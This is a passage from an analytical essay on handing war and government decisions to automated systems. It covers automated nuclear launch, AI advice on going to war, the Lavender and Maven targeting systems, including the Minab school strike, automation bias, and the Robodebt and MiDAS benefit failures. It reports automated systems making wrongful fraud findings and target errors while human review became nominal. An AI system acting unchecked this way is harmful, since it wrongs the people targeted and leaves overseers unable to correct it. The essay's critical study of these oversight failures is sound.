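Lowther and McGiffin would guard against false alarms by having several algorithms of different designs assess the same data and calling in a person if the algorithms disagree. This might well have caught the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when satellites reported missiles but radars detected nothing. It would help less against an error that reached all the algorithms. For example, the training tape that misled an American warning computer in 1979 could have fed them all the same simulated attack.

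An early reply in War on the Rocks called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster" and said the pair had misjudged both the threat and the technology. Even if their account of the threat is right, their own list includes a good alternative, which is to make more of the weapons able to survive a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise think that forces able to survive and retaliate are a nuclear power's most reliable protection against a rival's automated threats. In the model, spending money on hiding submarines lowers B without raising f.

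### Threats that nobody can recall

Automation might make a state's threats more believable as well as speed up its decisions. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. The worse the war would be, the more reason the other side has to expect the threatening state to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has a good chance of winning. An automated launch system might make a threat believable in the same way, since a computer will carry out a suicidal threat if it is programmed to. So higher stakes can make automation more attractive to a ruler who wants others to believe his threats.

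Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read that in 2030 Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support Britain in ignoring it. They then answered again after reading a second version, in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon. Putin kept control of the launch in one variant of this threat, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the NATO operation.

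In the first study, in 2023, about half of the 800 citizens read each variant. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to cross Putin's line. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

The wording may have helped, because it explicitly said that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence for a second study of about 1,060 citizens in 2024. Participants again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. In their 2026 article on the research, Schwartz and Horowitz put the credibility gap at over 13 points, for a sample of more than 1,000 citizens.

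In the third study, 117 MPs read both variants in random order. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower, or roughly ten MPs, when the threat was automated. Yet the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack at 39.1 percent with the automated system and 38.5 percent without it. They also did not see a significantly greater risk of an accidental launch under automation, whereas citizens in the first study had put that risk more than 13 points higher.

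It is odd that MPs gave way more readily to a threat they found no more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, because nobody can reason with a computer, or that a retreat might be easier to explain to voters if a machine was involved. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. It also included so few MPs that the effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

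A ruler could also get much of the benefit without a machine. In the first study, the share of citizens who thought a nuclear attack more likely than not rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Participants were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed a large practical obstacle. A real ruler would have to convince his enemies that it was on, presumably without showing them the code. If he could do that, he might also be able to convince them when it was off, and get the advantage without the risk.

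On the illustrative figures above, a system that launched wrongly once in a thousand years would kill an average of 100,000 people a year, and faster retaliation would offset only 1,000 of those deaths. A leader who cared about those lives would need an enormous gain from coercion to make up for the rest. A leader who was losing a war and expected to lose power or his life with it might not weigh the deaths at all. High stakes are therefore a reason for restraint mainly for leaders who care about the losses and have other ways to protect their forces.

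### Who decides to go to war

Among decisions that need not involve nuclear weapons, going to war is the closest match to nuclear launch. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces the second of two collections of articles on AI and this decision. Erskine and Miller object that scholars and diplomats have concentrated on how armies use AI during a war and neglected how it might affect whether a war begins. They call it inevitable that AI will contribute more directly to decisions to go to war, though they acknowledge that this remains speculative.

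They also describe a "regulatory blind spot". Governments have broadly agreed that people should decide on nuclear use, but have rarely discussed limits on AI in the decision to go to war. The two world wars killed tens of millions of people, nearly all of them with conventional weapons. If catastrophic stakes were enough to produce a rule requiring human control, governments would probably have one for going to war as well.

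This is weak evidence against the stakes explanation. Erskine and Miller point out that software that advises a cabinet doesn't look like a weapon, that governments deliberate about war in secret, and that they dislike outside limits on their right to fight. Perhaps governments also see no need to forbid something that nobody is proposing.

There is little reason to propose handing AI the decision to start a war of choice. A government that plans to invade a neighbor usually has weeks or months to prepare, so q is close to zero and a faster decision gains it almost nothing. People have kept this decision, but they have faced little pressure to give it up, so we can learn little about restraint from this case. The pressure is greater in self-defense, where an attack may arrive within minutes or, in cyberspace, faster than anyone can react.

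### Advice that an attack is coming

Machines can influence a decision to go to war even when people formally make it. Many governments and lawyers hold that a state may use force against an imminent attack, so the decision can depend heavily on judging whether an attack is imminent. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, expected states to use machine learning to help make that judgment. A program might estimate the probability of an attack and compare the consequences of striking a rival that was never going to attack with those of waiting for one that was. According to Erskine and Miller, contractors have reportedly already tested systems for anticipating military aggression, including in work with American special forces.

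Such programs learn which signs preceded past attacks, but they have few examples to learn from. As Deeks and colleagues note, states have recognized relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and these differ so much that one may be a poor guide to the next. Preparing for war can also look the same as bluffing. Iraq moved troops toward the Kuwaiti border before invading in 1990, and did so again later in the decade without invading. A program that had learned from the invasion could easily have predicted another one.

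Governments may also build their own suspicions into the software. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. A bad assessment brought the two sides closer to war even though no machine had authority to launch anything.

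Contributors to Erskine and Miller's collection disagree about whether advice from AI would improve decisions. In Erskine and Miller's summary, Vold thinks it could help commanders by narrowing their options and compensating for fatigue, while Renic fears that relying on it would keep leaders from developing the moral and political judgment they need. Erskine and Miller themselves worry that the eighteen organizations in the American intelligence community could each build their own systems and present the president with conflicting conclusions. That would be confusing, but it could also help by giving the president a reason to ask why the conclusions differ. Leaders deciding whether to go to war often have days to ask, more time than they would have in a launch-on-warning crisis.

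### Going to war by automatic reply

A government can also delegate the start of a war without meaning to. As far as Deeks and colleagues knew in 2018, most cyber defenses blocked hostile traffic or disconnected the threatened network. States could also program their defenses to strike back at the attacker's computers. To do this lawfully, the program would have to determine whether the incoming operation amounted to an armed attack and then keep its response necessary and proportionate. Deeks and colleagues warn that two states with such programs could be in an armed conflict "without either immediately knowing it".

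Missile defense has a similar boundary. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile over the defender's own waters does not attack anyone, but if the same system also fires at the launcher, it strikes another country and probably kills some of its soldiers. The technical difference may be small, because the radar track that guides the interceptor can also show where the missile came from. But an official who authorizes automatic counterfire has in effect approved an act of war in advance and left a machine to judge when the conditions for it are met.

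An enemy could exploit a state's automatic retaliation by routing an attack through a third country's power grid. The automatic response would damage that grid, and the third country might then retaliate against the state. Deeks and colleagues add that the attacker could plant fake communications and forged video to make the third country look guilty. A person might wonder why a country with no quarrel had suddenly attacked, but checking would take up the time that automation was meant to save.

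Deeks and colleagues recommend restricting what such programs may do and having them alert people under certain conditions. A stricter rule would let machines block attacks but leave every counterattack to a person. The threshold model supports this rule where blocking alone stops most of the damage, because automating the counterattack may then prevent little additional harm, while a mistaken counterattack could lead to war. The rule is harder to follow when the only way to stop an attack is to disable its source.

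### Small actions that add up to a war

The same problem can arise when states automate something less drastic than a counterattack. Erskine and Miller discuss an article by Ashley Deeks, one of the lawyers who wrote the 2018 paper, in which underwater drones escalate a confrontation partly because they cannot interpret a warning shot. In her scenario, one state's drones approach another's and examine them with sonar. The second state's drones jam the sonar, as they were trained to do. The first state's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and the second state's drones respond with missiles. Each state might have approved its own drones' behavior without foreseeing how the two sets of rules would interact.

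Even if each step is unlikely to lead to war, the risk can become large when machines take many such steps. Suppose an automated response has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war. An official approving one response might reasonably ignore that risk. But if the state's machines make 2,000 such responses in a year, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one war is about 18 percent. In a real crisis, the responses would come close together and each would make the next more likely, so most of the risk would fall within the few days of the crisis.

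The assumed chance may be far too high. States routinely intrude on one another's computer networks without going to war, and the loss of an unmanned machine is easier to accept than the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed too many people for the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But in that case a person decided whether to retaliate. Erskine and Miller point out that deterrence assumes human deliberation and restraint on the other side, and drones that follow their rules of engagement may have neither.

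One remedy is to limit automatic responses in total rather than judge each one separately. A state could let its machines respond a fixed number of times, or up to a certain level of damage, before they need a person's approval to continue. This would work somewhat like trading halts on stock exchanges. A state can adopt such a limit alone, but its commanders will worry that the enemy's machines might keep firing after theirs have stopped.

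### Conventional strikes on nuclear forces

Attacking some conventional targets is also dangerous because a rival's nuclear deterrent depends on them. Erskine and Miller describe several ways AI could put that deterrent at risk. Constant surveillance and rapid analysis could reveal mobile missile launchers, and better ocean sensing could help find submarines. AI could also improve conventional strikes on nuclear forces, or cyberattacks meant to stop an enemy from launching. They don't expect this to make a disarming strike feasible soon. But a leader who merely fears losing his nuclear weapons may feel pressure to use them while he still can.

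Suppose a program orders a conventional strike on a mobile launcher that will kill 20 soldiers, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the enemy takes it for the start of a disarming attack and fires nuclear missiles, killing 100 million people. That chance adds 10,000 expected deaths, so setting L at 20 would underestimate it by a factor of about 500. Both states could still be keeping their promise of human control over nuclear launch, because the enemy's leader would make the launch decision himself, in a crisis the program had helped to create.

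Attacks of this kind do not always escalate. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the raid left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles intact, so Russia had little reason to fear for its ability to retaliate. A campaign against those forces would test Russia's restraint much more severely.

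The obvious precaution, requiring a person's approval for any strike on nuclear forces, would depend on the system recognizing those forces. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a drone may be unable to tell which one a launcher is holding. To be safe, the rule would have to cover every DF-26 launcher, including those about to fire conventional missiles at American ships. A commander would most want to hit those launchers without waiting for approval.

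## Rare decisions and routine ones: targeting and public administration

A commander who needs approval for every strike on a missile launcher may have to ask dozens of times a day, while a president can serve eight years without having to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The rarity of launch decisions might explain the restraint over them, whatever the stakes, because reserving a decision for the head of government is little burden if it almost never comes up.

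A decision is rare here if the people entitled to make it seldom face it. In the threshold model above, k is the yearly burden of keeping a person in the decision. Most of k is the review workload, which is the number of decisions multiplied by the time a person needs to judge each one.

### What careful review costs

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Leaders have occasionally had to consider it at short notice. In January 1995, Russian officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin when a Norwegian research rocket appeared on their radars. But even if an alarm like that came every year and took an hour of the president's time, it would add little to the president's workload. States also pay for aides who carry the codes and officers who staff command centers around the clock, but they would need most of these people to run a nuclear force anyway.

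Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day for conventional strikes. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in 5.6 hours. At 30 minutes each, with one reviewer per target, the work would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander each spent half an hour on every target, the army would need 250 shifts a day.

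An army with only ten reviewers can give each target just under five minutes. If that is too little, it can strike fewer targets, delegate the decisions to the software, or speed up the approvals until they are nominal. The last choice is the most tempting, because the army can still truthfully say that a person approves every strike. DiNapoli objects that "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for what the human does, so a glance and a half-hour examination both qualify. He also quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

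A large military can easily afford 500 hours of review. At $100 an hour, that would cost $50,000, while a single Tomahawk cruise missile costs around $2 million. So wages can't explain why an army would skimp on review. It is harder to find enough people who have the training, the security clearance and the authority to refuse, and to have them all available on the day the targets are due.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

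The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the magazines +972 and Local Call, relying on unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune's summary of his report (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. The list of potential targets reportedly had as many as 37,000 names at one point.

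In the passage Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was a man. At that pace, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or almost four months for 20 reviewers working without a day off.

Abraham's sources also said that the army knew the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. On a list of 37,000, that would be about 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex would catch women listed by mistake but not men.

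The army disputed this account, saying that the program's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Fortune could not verify what the unnamed sources had said. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders required before a strike. If so, the important human decision was where to set that threshold, and commanders made it once for thousands of people.

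Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, compare these reports with nuclear early warning. A leader who receives a missile warning is short of time because the missile is already on its way. In Gaza, they argue, superiors created the time pressure by expecting people to keep up with the machine. Another Israeli program, the Gospel, reportedly helped raise the output of the army's targeting division from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

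Some officers evidently saw human approval as an obstacle. The opening of Abraham's article, which Lifeboat Foundation's *'Lavender'* reproduces, quotes a 2021 book whose author complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Abraham attributes the book to the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. An organization that sees approval this way will count a faster check as an improvement, even if it catches fewer mistakes.

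### The American campaign in Iran

The best-documented American case is the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, in which US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software program. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on a single map and uses AI to label possible targets. It then ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike a target, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. It also uses large language models to look for patterns and suggest courses of action.

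American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, gives 5,500 strikes for the first 11 days. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The table shows what it would take for one person to review each target at these rates.

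| | Targets per day | Hours at 20 seconds each | Hours at 30 minutes each | Eight-hour shifts at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 | 5.6 | 500 | 63 |
| Iran, average of first 11 days | 500 | 2.8 | 250 | 31 |
| Iran, average of first 38 days | 342 | 1.9 | 171 | 21 |
| Gaza, reported output with the Gospel | 100 | 0.6 | 50 | 6 |

Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. He also said that with AI, work that used to take hours or days took seconds. Nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target.

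One target on the first day was an elementary school in Minab, where American missiles killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, but officials who took part in it described it to reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed it as a military site. For years, satellite images had shown separating walls and a playground. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

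People did review the site. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally examine a target in turn, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the same wrong assumption apparently went uncorrected through several of these stages. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) says that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target. In the Lavender allegation, one person barely looked, whereas here several people may have looked at the same outdated record. More time would not have helped them much unless they had used it to check another source, such as a recent photograph or the school's website.

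Sources disagree about how far AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials blamed the people who had compiled the target lists and said AI might well have detected the school. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But according to the Los Angeles Times, investigators found that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information. These accounts are compatible, because people made the original mistake and others may have seen less reason to check for it if they expected the software to flag it.

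Staff cuts made a second check of targets less likely. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. If planners had five working days to check 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent 24 minutes on each, but one person less than two and a half. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published a letter with a question about whether the Pentagon had enough targeting staff for large operations.

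Yet the deadline was less binding than it appears from these numbers. Albergotti's sources think the compound had been on a target list that the military built up over decades. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 fixed sites would take one person about a quarter of a working year, so the Pentagon could have checked them all in peacetime and refreshed the checks before a war. The military has a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting. It is optional, and according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether Central Command used it before the strikes.

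Automation could also have given people more time for each target. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon project that produced Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software did all the gathering and the number of targets stayed the same, analysts could spend about thirty times as long on analysis, the part that needs judgment. The Pentagon seems to have used much of the time saved to handle more targets and shrink teams instead. According to CSIS, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 people.

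After Minab, Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The program can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag signs of civilian use, although it cannot correct the official databases. This could make careful review much faster. If the software flagged 50 targets out of 1,000, people could spend half an hour on each of those and finish in about three shifts. But they would presumably approve the other 950 with little scrutiny, so any mistake the software missed would probably go unnoticed.

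It is also unclear how much the speed achieved. American planners wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a good reason to hit some targets quickly. But O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still striking American forces in the region nearly nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If Feldstein is right, the armed forces gave up review time for a smaller advantage than they thought.

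### Do people trust the machine too much?

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer may defer too readily to the machine, a tendency called automation bias. Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject advice they have good reason to follow.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that their adviser was highly competent, others that it was less competent.

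People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to how beginners in many fields overestimate their understanding. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also made a difference.

In a follow-up study in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets were less prone to over-trust. This is encouraging because it suggests that military education helps, though the researchers say they cannot prove that the training made the difference. The cadets were also volunteers from a single academy, answering a survey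 that typically took 12 minutes. Their situation was very different from that of an officer approving his six-hundredth target of the day while a superior waits for the list.

Better software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent. Users who see a tool fail that often have good reason to check it. If accuracy rose to 99 percent, 1,000 proposals would still include about ten mistakes, but a reviewer might see hundreds of correct ones in a row and stop checking.

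Incentives also favor approving the machine's recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who wrongly overrides the machine will take the blame personally, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the machine. More time to decide would not change that, and officers would need to know that a reasonable refusal will not damage their careers.

But training people simply to distrust machines would be a mistake. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

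### Benefits, debts and fraud

Governments have also automated routine decisions about their own citizens, where no enemy forces them to act quickly. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It searched claims for discrepancies and sent the claimants a questionnaire. If they didn't answer in time, or gave answers that the program treated as suspicious, it could find them guilty of fraud without any official reviewing the case. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds to collect them.

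The state later reviewed 62,784 of these fraud findings. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 percent of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44 percent were wrong. Human involvement may have cut the error rate roughly in half, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Still, it offered little protection, since almost half of the findings involving staff were wrong. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and refunds and a class-action settlement followed.

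Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, used a simpler calculation. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the Australian tax year, from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation would assign her A$1,000 for each of those fortnights, and the government would conclude that she had been overpaid. She would then have to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

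Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. At its height, the scheme handled about 20,000 a week. If a proper check takes two hours, the old volume needed about 23 full-time officials and the peak volume would have needed more than 1,000. The government left the checking to the people who received the letters instead of hiring those officials.

Under the scheme, which was meant to save money, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million of it. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one of these debts was invalid, and it announced refunds in May 2020. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

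The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved less delegation. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, with foreign nationality as one of the risk factors. Officials then examined the high-scoring applications, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why the model had picked an application. As officials and courts interpreted the law, parents who made a small mistake could have to repay an entire year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. By 2025 the government had recognized some 40,000 parents as victims. That figure includes investigations in which the model played no role, so it isn't an error rate for the model. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

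A recent British case ended faster. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit payments to about 23,500 families after travel records suggested they had left the country for good. Some had only gone on vacation and come home by a route the records missed. HMRC had also dropped a comparison with payroll data that would have shown many of the parents still working in Britain. Thousands of the families were entitled to the money. Within months, HMRC had apologized, brought back the payroll check and promised to give families time to respond before it stopped their payments.

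No foreign rival would have gained anything in these cases if an official had taken another week to decide. The governments wanted to save staff time, recover money or catch fraud. So states hand decisions to machines even without an arms race, and a treaty between rivals would do nothing to stop this kind of delegation. The competitive argument has a broader version, in which institutions delegate because machines are cheaper, and these cases fit it better than they fit the version about speed in war.

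These decisions also have far lower stakes than a nuclear launch, which might explain why governments were so careless with them. Robodebt helps separate the effect of stakes from the effect of volume. A false debt did at least as much damage in 2016 as it had a few years earlier, when officials still checked each case. The largest change was in the number of cases the government wanted to process. This is good evidence that volume matters even when the stakes for each person stay the same, though it isn't conclusive, because the government also wanted to reduce welfare spending.

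Governments can reduce the workload without giving up human judgment where it matters most. A US Medicare pilot program, announced in 2025 for six states, lets companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments but requires a licensed clinician to make any refusal. If 900 out of 1,000 requests are straightforward approvals, clinicians need to examine only the other 100. But the government pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they have a reason to hurry clinicians toward a refusal.

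### Rare decisions with machine-made options

If a low workload is enough to keep a decision with humans, many other decisions should be easy to keep too. The US Congress last declared war in 1942. A French president has used the sweeping emergency powers in Article 16 of the constitution only once, in 1961. Leaders also seldom ratify major treaties, dissolve parliaments or appoint judges to the highest court. At five hours each, 50 such decisions a year would take a president 250 hours, or about six working weeks. No government would hand these powers to AI to save that time.

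People still make these decisions, as the explanation predicts. But this is weak support, because nobody has pressed leaders to give them up, and because rulers may be guarding their own power. We would learn more from a government that automated one of these decisions despite the tiny saving, or that kept careful human review of a decision it makes thousands of times a day. Criminal trials come close to the second case. Courts in large countries hear thousands of cases a day, and governments still pay for judges because the law gives defendants a right to be heard. So a heavy workload creates pressure to delegate, but a state willing to pay for human judgment can resist it.

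A rare decision can also lead to many routine ones. President Trump decided once to go to war with Iran, and his forces then struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. Australian ministers approved Robodebt, which then produced hundreds of thousands of debts. People made the top-level decision in both cases, but that did little to protect the schoolchildren in Minab or people with false debts. A promise that people will make "the decision" therefore protects people much less if it covers only the initial decision.

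Rare decisions often rely on information that is handled routinely. A president may never have to consider a launch, but warning systems process sensor readings every second, and nobody could review them all. Software could also filter the president's options. If it generates 300 possible responses to a crisis and shows him the three it ranks highest, he makes the final choice but never sees the other 297. The software may have rejected those for good reasons, but it may also have dropped the option of waiting a day because someone set it to rank responses by how quickly they would take effect.

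When a decision is rare and there is time, the remedy takes little work. A government considering a treaty or a war of choice could have ten analysts spend a week going through the rejected options and the raw intelligence. That takes about 400 hours, less than spending half an hour on each of a single day's targets in the example above. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning has no time for such a review, so it has to happen in advance, when planners choose the options and engineers decide what the software may filter out.

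That preparation is harder for nuclear decisions because AI systems have so few nuclear crises to learn from. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that a system trained on other crises may misread the signals. The people who check the system also have too few cases to learn from. A benefits official who is told which of the software's findings did not hold up can learn over thousands of claims where it tends to go wrong, but a president facing his first nuclear alert has no such experience to draw on.

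## The absence of combat feedback

No army has fought a nuclear war against an enemy that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so generals have as little experience of one as presidents do. In most other kinds of fighting, combat shows an army whether its systems are reliable, and armies that chose badly lose battles to opponents with better systems. An army can also get evidence of reliability without risking defeat. For example, a navy learns a lot about an interceptor's reliability by test-firing it a hundred times.

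Nuclear weapons have produced very little evidence of this kind and no such punishment. When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, no other country had the bomb, so those attacks are not evidence of how two nuclear powers would fare against each other. Peacetime tests cover only parts of the process. According to Hackaday's *If They Fire The Nukes, Will They Even Work?* (2023), nobody has tested an intercontinental missile with a live nuclear warhead, because the rocket might explode on the pad or come down in the wrong place.

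### Competition without losers

Rivalry removes slow decision-makers only when they lose, so the competitive argument depends on defeat. Those who survive a defeat can learn from it only if they can tell that delegation made the difference. If automation raised an air defense unit's win rate from 50 to 60 percent, the unit would need about 200 engagements to have a good chance of telling the improvement from luck. Nuclear forces have had no engagements to learn from, but in Ukraine, where each side keeps adapting to the other's jamming, 200 engagements may take only days.

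A lack of combat feedback removes one source of pressure to delegate, but fear of defeat can still create some of that pressure. The Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they feared losing a nuclear war. A government can also copy a rival's system because the rival boasts about it, or because its own officers did badly in an exercise.

The absence of combat feedback also removes a check on bad decisions. An army at war will soon find out if its automated air defenses keep missing, but a state could keep a badly designed automated nuclear launch system for forty years and see no harm from it until it failed. Nuclear powers would probably change little if rivalry worked only through defeat in war. But rivalry also works through fear, so they may adopt systems that no war would have favored.

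### How many quiet years are enough

Without a war, the most obvious evidence that a system is safe is that it hasn't failed yet. If a system fails at an average rate of f times a year, the chance that it goes n years without failing is e^(−fn), which falls to 5 percent when fn is about 3. After n years without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of such a record would have been below 5 percent.

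Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death might still have a true death rate as high as 3 percent.

The threshold model gave the rates of wrongful action above which delegation does more harm than good. Setting 3/n equal to each rate and solving for n gives the length of clean record a state would need.

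| | Warship in combat | Nuclear launch, forces likely to survive | Nuclear launch, whole arsenal at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even rate | 1 a year | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Clean system-years needed | 3 | 300,000 | 600 |
| Time needed with nine systems | 4 months | 33,000 years | 67 years |

Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 observations. A navy can meet that minimum over three years by counting days instead of years, since three years contain 1,095 days. The days would have to be in combat, because a quiet patrol does not show how the system behaves when missiles and airliners are in the sky together. A large navy at war could still collect them in weeks.

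No state could collect 300,000 system-years. The 600 in the last column is more worrying, because a state could conceivably collect that many, and the state most afraid of losing its weapons is the one that would settle for it. Perimeter, the closest thing to a real example, has been in service since 1985 without a known wrongful launch. Forty-one years without one would rule out only failure rates above about one in 14 years. The system may have been switched on for very little of that time, in which case its record rules out even less.

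The rule also assumes independent events and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a statistics textbook summary. Launch systems would violate both assumptions. A flaw that appears only when two rivals are on high alert would stay hidden through any number of calm years, then could cause a failure on any day of a crisis. If such crises fill ten days in a decade, a century of service provides only 100 days of relevant experience. Conditions also change whenever engineers update the software or an enemy builds a new missile, and each important change should restart part of the count.

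A state also should not treat the upper bound as its best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on estimating the risk of events that have not yet happened, warns that using the 95 percent bound to be safe can backfire in later calculations. It recommends using all the available information, which here would include engineering tests and the record of similar software. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that comparing options by their bounds can lead to incoherent judgments. For example, a new program that has run for ten years without a failure has a bound of 0.3 failures a year, while an older one that has run for 100 years without a failure has a bound of 0.03. The older program looks ten times safer only because it has been running for longer.

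### False alarms and exercises

Nuclear forces do get some feedback in peacetime. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 tested whether people would act on a mistaken warning, and they refused. A state could test a machine in a similar way by running it for years on live sensor data, with no connection to the missiles, and counting how often it would have fired.

Every alarm so far has been false, so this evidence bears on f, the rate of wrongful launches, but not on how often people would be too slow in a real attack or how many lives a faster response would save. A machine that never fired would pass the background test perfectly.

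Exercises have the opposite bias. They mainly test whether crews can carry out an order quickly, and crews who suspect that an alert is a drill have no reason to agonize over it. Officers could make exercises a better test by inserting false warnings and rewarding the people who catch them, but someone would still have to invent the warnings.

### Language models in war games

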